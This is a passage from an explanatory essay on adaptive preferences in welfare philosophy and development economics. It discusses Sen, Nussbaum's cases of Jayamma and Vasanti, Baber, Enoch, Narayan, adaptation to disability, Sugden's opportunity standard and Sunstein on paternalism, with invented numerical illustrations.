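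Sen later found a similar pattern among Indian states. People in Kerala live longer than people in Bihar but report far more illness. Kerala has an older population, better schools and more doctors, so its residents have more illnesses to report and are more likely to recognise them. Some people may therefore understate their deprivation without being resigned to it, because they don't know what good health is like.

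### How low expectations can lead to a smaller share

A woman who expects little may receive less as a result. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, argued that inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived", and he warned against treating a lack of protest as evidence of equality. He calculated that India, with the same number of men, would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched the African average. Many of these missing women had presumably died of neglect that few people in their families called unjust.

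Sen described the household as a place where people cooperate to produce things but have conflicting interests in dividing them. We can illustrate Sen's argument with the mathematician John Nash's bargaining formula, which selects the division that maximises the product of the two people's gains over what each would have without an agreement.

Suppose a couple can share ten units of food if they stay together. If they separate, she will have two units and he will have four. If x is her share, the formula maximises

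(x − 2)(6 − x),

which gives her four units and him six. If she had a job that would let her buy four units on her own, her share would rise to five.

Now suppose she has no such job and also counts every unit that her husband eats as half a unit for herself. She then sees her gain from staying as ½x + 1, and the formula maximises

(½x + 1)(6 − x).

Her share falls to two units, the same as she would have alone, although she believes she is much better off in the marriage. Her concern for her husband may be sincere and even admirable, but it doesn't nourish her. If eating less also makes her less able to work next year, her bargaining position will get worse.

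Sen claimed, without committing himself to a formula, that a person tends to get less if she has a poor alternative, gives her own well-being little weight, or appears to contribute little. In one study he cites, Zarina Bhatty found that most women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad thought their families treated them better because of their earnings. Maria Mies found much less benefit among lace makers in Narsapur. Their lace sold on the world market, but they made it at home, and they and their families thought of the work as a spare-time activity.

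Sen also compared five regions of Africa and Asia. Women tended to live longer relative to men in regions where more women did paid work, but Northern Africa, which had by far the lowest share of women in paid work, did not have the lowest ratio of female to male life expectancy. Sen recognised that a comparison of only five regions can be no more than suggestive.

### The woman at the brick kiln

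In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum illustrated Sen's argument with the case of Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her family also divided its income unfairly. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma did not protest, or even waste energy getting upset, because she knew that nothing would change. Nussbaum thought Jayamma also had no sense that anyone was wronging her.

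Jayamma's acceptance of lower pay than men is hard to judge if we treat it as a single preference. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) recommends distinguishing between adaptive beliefs, choices, desires and values instead. Jayamma believes that her wages cannot rise, chooses to keep working without complaint, and doesn't long for a better job. She may or may not also hold the value that men ought to earn more. If she doesn't, a credible offer of equal pay might be enough to change her belief, choice and desire. If she does, changing could be painful, since people's values are central to their sense of who they are.

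Elster's test depends on whether Jayamma had a desire she could not satisfy and lost it without noticing. To apply it, we would need to know whether she ever wanted equal pay. Nussbaum describes no such desire, and Jayamma, unlike the fox, seems well aware of why she doesn't dwell on the matter. If she once resented her wages and decided to stop thinking about them, she is closer to the runner who took up swimming. Injustice also plays no part in the test, so the result would be the same if a drought had kept everyone's wages low.

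Other philosophers ask whether her attitude is really her own. In a 2005 article, "Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests", Anita Superson considered theories that count only the desires a person would have if she were rational and well informed. She argued that these theories still count some desires that oppression has produced. A woman could know every fact about the kiln, reason perfectly well, and still think her interests come second. Superson therefore added the condition that the person appreciate her own equal worth.

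If Jayamma met this condition, she might still carry bricks because she would need the money. But she could hardly think it right that men earned more for lighter work. Her decision to stay therefore passes Superson's test, but any belief that the pay is fair fails it. The test relies on the claim that people have equal worth, which few readers will dispute. It does not establish what would make her life go better, since a woman who demands equal pay and loses her job keeps her self-respect but may go hungry.

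In *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000), Natalie Stoljar discussed women who had taken risks with contraception, some of them influenced by the idea that having children proves that one is a real woman. Many had thought carefully about what they were doing, so a test that looks only at how well a person reasons would count their choices as autonomous, or self-governed. Stoljar found such a test inadequate because she thought a choice is not autonomous if it rests on a false and oppressive norm that the person has absorbed.

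Jayamma's silence fails the test if she keeps quiet because she thinks men deserve more for being men, and passes if she keeps quiet because she thinks the owner would dismiss her for complaining. Nussbaum's description fits the second explanation better but does not rule out the first, and Jayamma could have both reasons. Even a clear answer would concern her autonomy more than her welfare, since a worker can autonomously accept a job that ruins her back.

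Nussbaum's own test is whether a person has a minimum level of each of ten central capabilities, which include life, bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, play and control over one's environment. A society should bring everyone up to that level. The capabilities are opportunities, so a person who fasts for religious reasons may still have the capability to eat well, while a person who is starving does not. In *Feminism and International Development*, the introduction to her book, Nussbaum concludes that unequal social and political circumstances give women "unequal human capabilities". Jayamma falls short because she cannot seek work on equal terms with men, and we can judge this without knowing what she thinks about it.

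This makes the list useful when people's answers are unreliable, but we can't use it to determine whether hierarchy shaped Jayamma's attitude. We also have to defend it to people who rank its items differently or reject some of them. It offers no guidance when there isn't enough money to bring everyone up to the minimum, or when some people want to graze land that others want as a nature reserve.

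Khader's three conditions concern whether a preference is at odds with basic flourishing, where it formed, and whether better circumstances would change it. Jayamma's preference for kiln work over no work does not meet the first condition, because unemployment would be worse for her. Her acceptance of the unequal pay probably meets all three, provided her wages are too low to cover her basic needs. The third condition is a prediction, so evidence about other women in her position can count for or against it.

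| Test | What it must know | Result for Jayamma |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Whether she lost a desire for better pay without noticing | Probably not adaptive |
| Superson | What she would want if she appreciated her equal worth | Staying in the job passes; thinking the pay fair fails |
| Stoljar | Whether her reasons include an oppressive norm | Fails if she thinks men deserve more; passes if she only fears dismissal |
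| Nussbaum | What she is able to do and be | She is deprived, whatever she wants |
| Khader | Whether her attitude harms her, where it formed and whether it would change | Accepting low pay is probably adaptive; preferring the kiln to no work is not |

None of these tests shows directly that the unequal standing of men and women caused Jayamma's attitude. Poverty alone might have caused it. We would learn more by comparing her with men who were equally poor, had equally few other jobs to go to, and earned less than the workers beside them. If such men usually complained and women like her didn't, we could reasonably suspect that her standing as a woman contributed to her silence. The Singur survey allows a similar comparison, because its widows and widowers had lived through the same famine.

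### Making the best of bad options

The philosopher H. E. Baber thinks Jayamma's preferences never changed. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber, 2017) treats a preference as a disposition to choose. Someone prefers x to y if she would choose x after proper thought and with all the relevant information, even if she feels no longing for x. A student who picks Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit may therefore prefer Sanskrit.

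Baber ranks Jayamma's situations as follows:

1. a better job, without frustration
2. her present job, without frustration
3. her present job, with frustration

Jayamma cannot get the first option, so she sensibly chooses the second over the third. She would take a better job if someone offered her one, so she is badly off by the standard of her own preferences. The same reasoning implies that fencing off the vine harms the fox, because he would have jumped for the grapes if they had ever come within reach and was simply wrong about what he preferred.

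If Baber is right, a government can justify giving Jayamma better options on the grounds that she already prefers them, without relying on a list of capabilities. This also answers the complaint that preference theories would leave contented poor people as they are. People can avoid frustration either by getting what they prefer or by ceasing to long for it, but only the first satisfies the preference. Baber, on a diet, no longer craves cheese, but she would still be better off if she could eat it without gaining weight.

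Another of Nussbaum's examples, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She believed she would be homeless if she left. Suppose she gave a home without beatings a score of 10, a home with occasional beatings 4, and homelessness 0. If p was the chance that her parents' family would take her in, leaving had an expected score of 10p, so she would stay as long as she thought p was below 0.4. Given custom, she had good reason to think it was low. But her family took her back, and she left her husband. Nothing in this suggests she ever came to like being beaten or to think it unimportant.

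Baber gives a similar account of surveys in which women say that a husband may be justified in beating his wife. The share of Nigerian women who said so fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39 per cent to 10 per cent over a similar period. She suspects that many women were reporting what their local code allowed, particularly if they knew of no other code. Education beyond primary school and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting the practice, which fits both her explanation and the view that schooling changed what women valued. Under either explanation, women's answers about whether a beating can be justified don't show that they would prefer to be beaten.

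The harder dispute concerns a group of women in Andhra Pradesh. Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001) described them as severely malnourished and without reliable clean water, but apparently not angry about it. After a government programme to raise their awareness, they demanded water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum thought the programme had challenged their entrenched preferences. Baber thinks they had always preferred clean water, and protested once they learned they might get it.

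The programme evidently gave the women both information and a new idea of what they were entitled to, so we can't tell from their protests which mattered more. A government could find out by telling some villages only that money for wells was available, while running the full programme in others. If both groups applied for wells equally often, that would support Baber. If information alone had little effect, the programme had probably changed more than the women's beliefs about what they could get.

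Baber accepts that preferences sometimes do change. She gives the example of several employees whom robbers held hostage in a Stockholm bank in 1973. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the prime minister and begged to leave with her captors, and she later said that her values had changed. Some of the hostages' behaviour may have reflected fear of a police attack, but that fear can't explain why they kept defending the robbers after their release. Baber contrasts the hostages with Vasanti and the women in Andhra Pradesh, who took better options once they believed they could have them.

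Baber's account works well for people who keep quiet because protest is useless or dangerous. It works less well for the widows in Singur, if they were speaking honestly. Nobody asked them to choose among bad options, and they would not have lost a job by saying that their health was "indifferent". The deferential wife is also a difficult case. If she heard about every other way of life and still put her husband's interests first, Baber would have to say that she prefers to do so. Baber allows that such women may exist but thinks they are uncommon.

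How uncommon adaptive preferences are depends partly on definitions. Baber counts learning about other moral codes as information, so a woman who gives up a belief in male authority after meeting women who reject it may have had the same preferences all along. Nussbaum would say that her preferences had changed. They could agree about everything that happened to her, but they would still disagree about a woman who learned the same things and kept the belief, because Baber could not then claim that she had a hidden preference for something better.

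### How other people judge a woman who endures violence

For *Adaptive Preferences* (2023), Urna Chakrabarty, Romy Feiertag and colleagues described a woman who endures domestic violence and tested whether ordinary people see her as irrational or as making the best of her situation. Respondents often thought she had adapted to her situation, and they also tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and a reflection of who she was.

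This counts against the claim that common sense regards such a woman as lacking reason or autonomy. It also suggests that people see adaptation and rational choice as compatible, although philosophers often present them as rival explanations. But people's judgments about a stranger in a short story are weak evidence about the mind of a real woman, who may know things about her husband that no story mentions.

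The researchers also found some tendency among respondents to blame the victim, and answers varied with gender and political orientation. Seeing a woman's choice as free may make it easier to hold her responsible for what follows. Philosophers who defend the rationality of women like Vasanti blame the lack of alternatives rather than the women. A campaign that describes abused women as rational choosers might therefore need to explain what options the women had.

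Changing the story's cultural setting did not change people's judgements. This is mildly reassuring, given the complaint that Western writers too readily see poor women elsewhere as dupes of their culture. But the respondents read about only one kind of case, and they might have judged an arranged marriage or a religious dress code differently.

### Whether it matters that a preference is adaptive

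Nussbaum and Baber disagree about how many preferences are adaptive, but both think the answer matters. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, doubts that it does. He takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive.

Cases that support him are easy to find. A man who wants a house by the sea learns that he will never afford one, and gradually becomes happy with his flat. A woman who has never had enough to eat gradually stops wanting more. The same process may have shaped both preferences, but only the second is worrying. Now suppose that a rich man has always thought food a waste of time and is starving himself. We would worry about him too, although he hasn't adapted to anything. The obvious explanation is that going without food is bad for people and living in a flat isn't.

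This is a serious problem for Elster's test, which depends only on how a preference formed. Khader can accept much of it, because her first condition already concerns what the preference is for. But she then has to explain why her other two conditions matter, because if going hungry is bad for the woman, it would be just as bad if she had grown up in comfort.

One answer is that the origin of a preference affects what we can learn from it. The hungry woman's contentment, like the deferential wife's approval, is weak evidence that her situation is good for her if she would have expressed it either way. Adaptation explains why the hungry woman's contentment gives us so little reason to doubt that her hunger is bad, though it isn't what makes the hunger bad.

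Knowing where a preference came from also helps to predict what will happen next. The hungry woman will probably want more food once it is reliably available, whereas the rich man already has a full refrigerator and needs a different kind of help. Khader's last two conditions are therefore useful to an aid agency deciding what to do. An agency that only wants to know whether someone is badly off could do without them, but it would then have to defend its view of what is good for her without appealing to her history.

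### A preference that is good for one self and bad for another

Both sides of this argument assume that an adaptive preference is either bad for a person or not. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same preference can be bad for someone from one point in time and unobjectionable from another. She relies on the idea of a transformative experience, which changes what a person cares about in ways they could not have understood beforehand.

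In a hypothetical case, a girl of sixteen wants to be a nurse, but her parents marry her to a farmer. By thirty, she cares more about her children and the farm than about anything else, and she has no wish to leave. The scores below are invented.

| | Life as a nurse | Life on the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by what she cares about at sixteen | 8 | 3 |
| Judged by what she cares about at thirty | 4 | 7 |

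The farm is better for the woman as she is at thirty, and taking her away to train as a nurse would not help her. But it was bad for her, at sixteen, to acquire a preference for the farm. Terlazzo can therefore say that the woman is right about her present life without concluding that her parents did her no harm.

The problem resembles the one in Voorhoeve's example of Paul, the artist who might become a banker, except that here other people made the change and left the girl little choice. Bykvist objects that attitudes you no longer have are irrelevant to how well your life is going, and he may be right about this one woman. But a law on the age of marriage applies to girls who are sixteen now, so his objection doesn't apply to their current attitudes. The law can give great weight to what they want, while a programme for married women can begin from what those women care about today.

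This is less helpful when one policy affects both groups. If a district pays for a nursing college by closing the clinic that serves the farms, someone has to compare the girls' gain with the women's loss. Terlazzo's argument also does not show that every preference becomes good for people once they have settled into it. A woman of thirty whose husband beats her may have grown used to the beatings without coming to care about anything the marriage gives her.

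The education ministry has only a few of these facts about the contented girls, but it can collect more. It could ask their brothers the same questions about study and work. If boys from the same poor families wanted to stay at school and the girls did not, poverty alone would be an unlikely explanation. The ministry could also promise each girl a payment equal to the wages she would lose, and guarantee her a job when she finished. Some would probably then choose the school, which would suggest that they had only been making the best of what they had. Others might still say that school is for boys, and it would have to decide how much weight to give that answer.

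## Deciding whether to discount a preference, and the charge of paternalism

If some of the girls still say that school is for boys, the ministry may want to discount their answer, since they would probably give it whether or not school was good for them. Critics will object that officials have no right to tell poor girls what is good for them, and that once the ministry starts discounting what girls say, it will end up running their lives.

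### Four responses to a doubtful preference

The ministry could ignore the preference and judge the school only by what it would do for the girls' health, safety and earnings. It could treat the preference as evidence of their welfare, but weaker evidence than the same answer from girls who grew up near a school. It could open the school and leave each girl to choose. Or it could invite the girls to discuss the choice with women who have studied and women who haven't, then ask them again.

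The ministry can give a girl's preference little or no weight without being paternalistic, because she can still take the job. It becomes paternalistic when it overrides or steers her choice for her own good, by making her attend or by refusing her a cash grant because she would spend it on something else.

A government can also override preferences without being paternalistic. In *Market Failure, Justice, and Preferences*, Macleod (2008) describes healthy people who would like to buy private health insurance in a pool limited to low-risk customers. A government that forbids this frustrates their preference, but does so to keep insurance within reach of people in poor health. The ministry could similarly make school compulsory for the sake of the girls' future children, though it would then need evidence that those children would benefit.

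Opening a school and letting the girls decide whether to attend is the hardest response to call paternalistic, but a good deal depends on the size of any grant and how the school is funded. A grant equal to the wages a girl loses by studying removes a cost, but a grant of three times those wages steers her toward school. And if the ministry pays for the school by ending a food subsidy that the families would rather keep, it overrides their preference about the subsidy to give the girls a choice about school.

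Inviting the girls to deliberate is paternalistic if the ministry has already chosen the answer and keeps holding meetings until they give it, but not if they can also change the ministry's mind. The political philosopher Monique Deveaux considers democratic deliberation as a way to contest customs such as Muslim women's veiling. She notes that people who want liberal democracies to restrict these customs often appeal to sexual equality but rarely spell out what it requires. In a deliberation, they would have to explain this to the women concerned. A public meeting is less useful where fathers speak first and daughters are afraid to contradict them.

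### How much depends on one weight

To see what discounting involves, take an invented service, a visiting nurse who costs £6 a month for each woman she sees. Women in villages without a nurse value her visits at £4 a month. Women who have had the visits for two years value them at £9. Let w be the weight on the first figure and 1 − w the weight on the second. The service is then worth

4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

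per woman. It covers its cost only if 9 − 5w is at least 6, which means that w must be 0.6 or less.

Two analysts can agree about everything the women said and still disagree about whether to recommend the nurse's visits. One might set w at 0.5, value the visits at £6.50 and recommend them, while the other sets it at 0.7, gets £5.50 and rejects them. More interviews wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the choice of w, even if it looks technical, is a value judgement about whose view of the nurse should count for more.

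Analysts who consult only people's current preferences also make this judgement, by setting w at 1 before the service exists and at 0 once it has run for a while. They would not hire the nurse, because £4 is less than £6, but once the service had run for a while they would keep her, because £9 is more than £6. Von Weizsäcker argues that adaptive preferences, in his technical sense, justify cost-benefit analysis as economists practise it, but he concedes that the method is still biased towards the status quo.

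As with the car-free centre, some of the gap may not come from a change in preferences. Perhaps women without the nurse don't know that she can treat a common infection, and would value her visits at £7 if they did. The analyst should then use £7 instead of £4. Both valuations would exceed the cost, so the nurse would pass the cost-benefit test however they were weighted. Or perhaps the women want the visits badly but have only £4 to spare. Their offer would then reflect their poverty, and giving it less weight because of adaptation would misdescribe them.

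Could the analyst calculate w instead of choosing it? If the two figures were both rough measurements of a single benefit, she could weight each by its reliability. Suppose the typical error in the first figure is twice as large as in the second. The usual statistical method weights each figure by one over its squared error, which gives

w = ¼ / (¼ + 1) = 0.2

and a value of £8. But to know how large the errors are, she would need some independent measure of how much the nurse benefits women, and with a good one she could do without their answers. If the women's values have changed, there may also be no single benefit for the two figures to measure.

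Circumstances also shaped the £9 figure, even though the women who gave it have tried the service. Any woman's figure depends partly on the care she is used to. After two years the village midwife may have given up for lack of work, so that losing the nurse would leave the women with nobody. They may also have come to see the nurse's visits as normal and give extra weight to losing them. Suppose that in a village with both a nurse and a midwife, women value the nurse at £7. With 7 in place of 9, the service is worth 7 − 3w and passes only if w is one third or less.

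### Women who bargain with bad options

Anyone who sets w low needs to be right that the women have adapted. Narayan (2002) argues in *Minds of Their Own* that Western discussions of women outside the West rely on two imaginary figures: the "prisoner of patriarchy", who has every oppressive custom forced on her entirely against her will, and the "dupe of patriarchy", who wholeheartedly accepts them all.

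Narayan contrasts both figures with the Pirzada women, who wear the burqa. They complain that it makes them giddy in hot weather and that they trip into drains because they can't see properly. They know that seclusion has kept them from education, and they call themselves "frogs in a well". Many also regard the burqa as part of who they are and value their standing with their elders. Some find it useful, since a woman can tell her husband she is going to the bazaar, go to the cinema instead and pass him unrecognised in the street.

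A woman like this chooses what Narayan calls a bundle of elements, and she can't take the ones she wants without the ones she doesn't. Suppose her standing in the community is worth 6 to her, and the burqa's discomfort subtracts 2 and the loss of freedom subtracts 3. Veiling then scores 1. If she would lose that standing by going unveiled, and that option scores 0, she veils. An observer who infers that she likes the burqa, or has stopped minding it, is wrong. If the elders would respect her without it, she could go unveiled and score 6.

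Narayan concludes that governments should widen such women's options through education, employment and secure rights, and should not forbid the customs. Police who tear off veils to make women more autonomous make them less free, and she asks readers to imagine officers chasing women who wear make-up. She thinks a thin standard of autonomy is enough to protect a choice from state coercion. A choice meets it if the person is an adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairments and nobody literally coerces her, even if she has only one morally acceptable option.

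This is a strong argument against forcing women to change. It is less informative about their welfare, since the deferential wife easily meets the thin standard and her life might still be bad for her. But it shows that an evaluator who discounts a choice can throw away good information. The Pirzada woman's choice reveals how much she values her standing, and a policy that took it away might well make her worse off.

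Another objection is that only some people have to defend their preferences. The philosopher Alison Jaggar complained that Nussbaum asks whether desires are adaptive only when they conflict with her list of capabilities. Women who say they want to own property have also learned to want it. Suppose that 60 of 100 women want the nurse and 40 don't, and that half the answers on each side would fail a fair test for adaptation. If an evaluator tests everybody and discards the answers that fail, 30 women are in favour and 20 against, so support stays at 60 per cent. If she tests only the women who don't want the nurse, 60 are in favour and 20 against, and support rises to 75 per cent. She should also test the landowner who sincerely believes he could not manage without servants.

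Khader answers the charge of insult by denying that a person with an adaptive preference has failed as an agent. A woman who eats last may manage the household's money shrewdly and give up food in return for her mother-in-law's support. We can think that she eats too little without thinking that she reasons badly. Khader thinks an aid worker who suspects that a preference is adaptive has a reason to consult the woman, who may show that the suspicion is mistaken. The aid worker still claims, as a doctor does, to know something about what is good for her, but much of the insult would come from not listening to her reply.

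Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth acting on, and his test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. David Enoch gives an example in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020). A teenager would most like to compose great music, but she discovers she lacks the talent, takes up philosophy and comes to prefer it. It would be odd to advise her to go on longing for music.

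Enoch points out that we first have to ask what the teenager prefers philosophy to. If she always ranked composing first, philosophy second and law third, then choosing philosophy over law involves no adaptation. Her preference is adaptive only if she would now choose philosophy even if she could compose, and Enoch finds Bruckner's discussion unclear about whether she would. Bruckner's test also has trouble with the deferential wife, who endorses her deference as fully as the teenager endorses philosophy.

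### Consent that injustice has shaped

"False consciousness" is a Marxist term for the beliefs and wants that lead people to accept their own oppression. Liberals have tended to avoid it because they think a person's consent matters a great deal. Enoch, a liberal, thinks consent matters because it lets people shape their own lives. He distinguishes two values in this. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it, and what he calls nonalienation if her own deep commitments determine it.

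Consider a young woman who half starves herself so that her husband can eat more than he needs, as women in her community commonly do. She has the last word on what she eats and fully approves of her choice, but Enoch still thinks it lacks the value of nonalienation. He thinks the problem is that her preference results from a social order that routinely violates her rights, so when she acts on it she is less like an author than a pawn in someone else's game. Preferring to go hungry isn't enough to create this problem, because another woman might do the same purely out of love, in a place where nobody expected it.

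Not every unjust cause has this effect. If a kidnapper locks a man in a room with a piano and the man comes to love playing, that love may be fully his own after his release. Enoch says the injustice must shape the preference "in the appropriate way", but admits he cannot fully explain what that way is. He also allows that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a person may later make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

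The hungry woman's choice therefore doesn't add the value to her life that a self-authored choice would have added, and the most important reason against interfering with it weakens or even disappears. That isn't itself a reason to interfere, and other reasons against interfering remain, since interventions often fail or do damage and her sovereignty is still at stake. Enoch thinks saying this doesn't insult her, because the fault lies in her situation and in the people responsible for it.

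His argument supports discounting less than it may seem to. He says that on a simple view, preferences are like itches, and an itch is a reason to scratch whatever its origin. So satisfying a preference shaped by injustice may benefit a person as much as satisfying any other, even if the preference lacks the value of autonomy. Giving it less weight as evidence of welfare requires a further reason, such as that the person would have had it however bad it was for them.

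On Enoch's account, a woman who makes the best of bad options keeps her full protection against interference. Taking away her best remaining option without improving the others would wrong her further. But her choice doesn't justify the options she was given. If a woman in a polygamous community becomes a man's third wife because staying single would mean a life of stigma, she has consented to marrying him rather than staying single, but not to having only those two options.

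The decision then depends on telling the two kinds of women apart. Suppose that 80 of 100 women who make the same choice are bargaining and 20 have absorbed an oppressive norm, and that an official classifies each woman correctly three times out of four. He will correctly identify 15 of the women who have absorbed the norm, but he will also put 20 bargainers in that group. More than half of the women whose choices he feels free to override would therefore be entitled to full protection. Enoch himself recommends modesty about such classifications.

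Jaggar's complaint applies here too. The injustice must typically have been done to the person who holds the preference. The husband grew up under the same norms and learned to expect the larger share, but the injustice was done to his wife, so his preference counts as his own and hers doesn't. If we use their preferences only as evidence about welfare, we can treat both alike. He would think he needed the extra food whether or not he did, so his opinion is weak evidence too.

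### Disabled people who value their lives

Some philosophers and health researchers have also applied the idea of adaptation to disabled people. They suggest that a woman who loses the use of her legs and later says her life is going well may have talked herself out of wanting what she can't have. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has spent much of her career answering such claims. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Barnes (2015) calls having to argue for the value of your own life strange and almost unnatural.

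The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) sets out the central argument of Barnes's *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), an early contribution to this debate. On some accounts, a preference is adaptive if a person has settled for something worse than she might have had. To apply this to a disabled woman who values her life as it is, we have to assume that being disabled is worse, which is what she denies. A sceptic therefore needs independent evidence that she is badly off, and without it he may only be repeating a prejudice. Her case differs from the hungry woman's because hardly anyone disputes that malnutrition is bad for people.

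To find out whether people adapt to disability, researchers need to survey the same people before and after they become disabled. A 1978 study of 29 paralysed accident victims and 22 lottery winners found that the accident victims rated their present happiness lower than a comparison group did, though people often cite it to show that both groups soon returned to their former happiness. As The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability* points out, most later studies also measured happiness only after the disability began, so they can't show whether it has returned to its earlier level.

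Surveys that follow the same people for years do better, but their results conflict. Pagán-Rodríguez (2011), in *Onset of disability and life satisfaction*, used a German survey to study men aged 21 to 58 between 1984 and 2006. Their life satisfaction fell significantly when they became disabled, but recovered as they adapted. Infurna and Wiest (2016), in *The Effect of Disability Onset Across the Adult Life Span*, used the same survey to study 4,372 men and women with an average age of 60. They found substantial, lasting falls, which were steeper among people who became disabled before 40 or after 65. The two samples differ in age and sex, which may account for some of the conflict. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, a study of 9,543 people in a British survey, describes the earlier evidence as inconclusive and warns that adaptation may differ between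 illnesses and between groups.

A lasting fall in reported satisfaction counts against the idea that disabled people will say they are content no matter what. Their answers evidently respond to changes in their lives, so an evaluator can learn something from them. A recovery is harder to interpret. A man who learns to get around town in a wheelchair has regained something anybody would value. Another man may only have stopped comparing himself with friends who go hiking. Both would report higher satisfaction in a survey, but whether both are better off depends on one's theory of welfare.

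The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports a 2023 review by Avram Hiller. In most of the studies he examined, disabled people rated their well-being somewhat lower than other people did, and people with certain disabilities rated it much lower. He doubted that prejudice and exclusion explained the whole difference, but he found strong support for the claim that most disabled people lead good lives. Other research has found that disabled people rate their lives much more highly than non-disabled people expect. A health service that relied on non-disabled people's guesses would therefore undervalue disabled people's lives.

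Life satisfaction also differs from preference. Enoch cites Peter Railton on people with permanent colostomies, who report more well-being than they had expected and more than people with temporary ones do. They would still rather not have a colostomy. Similarly, a wheelchair user who says her life is going well may still want a ramp, so a council can build one without doubting what she says.

A disabled person knows better than an evaluator how her life is going, but she has to estimate how it would have gone without the disability. Other people face the same difficulty when they judge major changes in their lives. A new father may say that he has never been happier, but the baby has changed his habits, goals and standards of comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia recommends using the same tests for adaptation in cases of parenthood, marriage and emigration as in cases of disability. Evaluators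 need some evidence that the two cases differ if they accept the father's word but doubt the disabled person's.

### Judging by opportunities

Robert Sugden, a critic of preference laundering, would replace preferences with opportunities as the standard of welfare. *Preferences versus opportunities* (Fumagalli 2022) explains and criticises this proposal. A person's opportunities are the set of options she can choose from. One set offers more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other plus something she might conceivably want. More opportunity is better for her whatever her current preferences, because it lets her satisfy any she comes to have.

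By this standard, a school that girls are free to attend makes them better off even if none of them wants to go. The ministry doesn't have to ask whether they have adapted or how much their present answers should count, and it has no reason to steer them.

Sugden's standard counts people as better off when they gain an option, even if none of them takes it and all of them would come to value it above its price with experience. Suppose a firm offers the nurse's visits to any woman who will pay £6 a month. Every woman is better off by this standard because she has an additional option. But the women value the visits at only £4, so nobody buys them, and nobody has the two years of visits that would raise that figure to £9.

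The district could instead tax each woman £6 and provide the nurse free. Each woman would gain a nurse and lose whatever she would have bought with the £6. Neither set of options contains the other, so the standard doesn't rank them. Fumagalli objects that many policies are like this. Counting options won't solve the problem, because three new brands of soap would then count for more than one nurse. We have to say which differences between options matter, and he thinks that is hard to do without asking what people prefer.

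He also doubts that more opportunity is always good for people. Extra options can make decisions harder or expose people to addiction. They can also hurt people who must deal with one another. If the kiln owner may hire anyone willing to work for less than the agreed wage, each worker gains the option of accepting less, but they may all end up with lower pay.

Sugden's proposal relies on an account of a responsible agent as someone who identifies with all her actions, past, present and future, even if they don't fit together. She regards her future preferences as her own, including those she would now rather not have, so an opportunity to restrict her later choices has no value for her. But people who set time limits on their phones do value such opportunities, as did the young nobleman with his document. Sugden considers reasonable cases of self-restraint exceptional, but Fumagalli replies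 that people restrain themselves all the time. He sees no good reason to favour the self who acts over the self who plans.

Fumagalli prefers to judge welfare by informed preferences, though he admits that economists need value judgements to work out what those are. His approach can correct a girl's false beliefs about school, but it helps less if she knows the facts and still thinks school is for boys. Sugden would at least make sure she could still go to school if she changed her mind.

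### When willingness to pay misleads

A city has to make its air cleaner for everybody or for nobody, so it can't leave the choice to individuals. Officials must decide what clean air is worth to people who have never breathed it. Economists usually ask what residents would pay. In *Miswanting* (2026), Cass Sunstein says this measure is generally reasonable but fails when people lack information or make predictable errors of judgement. He thinks adaptation may be the deepest problem. Residents may offer little for cleaner air because they have adjusted to dirty air, or because they have persuaded themselves that it is less dangerous than it is. In such cases, he wants governments to look directly at what would improve people's lives.

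In *Two Cheers for Willingness to Pay*, Sunstein (2026) still calls the use of this measure a precious human achievement for both autonomy and welfare, though he lists adaptive preferences among the philosophical objections to some uses of it. The city could follow both pieces of advice by reporting what residents would pay alongside how cleaner air would affect their lungs. If the two conflicted, it would have to decide how much weight to give each, as with the nurse.

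Even where people can choose for themselves, a government has to decide how far to guide them. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, describes three camps. Coercive paternalists favour mandates and bans. Libertarian paternalists favour nudges, such as warnings and automatic enrolment, which leave people free to choose otherwise. Antipaternalists would at most help people become better at choosing. He thinks each camp can be right about welfare in some circumstances. If people differ, nudges often do better than bans, because those with good reason to choose differently still can. If all or most people are making a mistake, the case for coercion is stronger. If people differ, know the facts and are free of bias, it makes sense to leave them alone.

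To use this scheme, the ministry has to know whether the girls who say school is for boys are making a mistake. An earlier article by Sunstein (2020), also called *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, distinguishes paternalism about means from paternalism about ends. A navigation device helps a driver reach a place she has chosen, and a calorie label can similarly help a dieter. Macleod also gives a person's deeper goals more authority than her ideas about how to reach them. If a girl wants to be a nurse and doesn't realise that nurses need certificates, the ministry can correct her without questioning her goals. But a girl who thinks school is for boys may be following a value, and then the ministry would have to dispute her ends.

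Sunstein proposes a presumption in favour of respecting choices that affect mainly the chooser, provided that she is informed and free of bias. He would let a government set this presumption aside if her ends make her life go worse, for example by leading to an early death for too little in return. He urges great caution, because reasonable people care about different things and weigh them differently. The presumption protects a well-informed adult better than it protects a girl of twelve, and many people who would never make a grown woman go to school would make her daughter go.

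The ministry could enrol every girl automatically and let any girl withdraw. This would be a nudge, and mildly paternalistic if it was meant for her own good. The ministry could also open the school, pay the grants and wait, without deciding how much to discount what the contented girls say. If it can afford the school or a well that their families would rather have, but not both, it has to decide on a discount. It should then publish the weight it used and the weight at which it would choose the well instead, so that people in the district can dispute its choice of weight.

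## Inferring values from choices made under constraint

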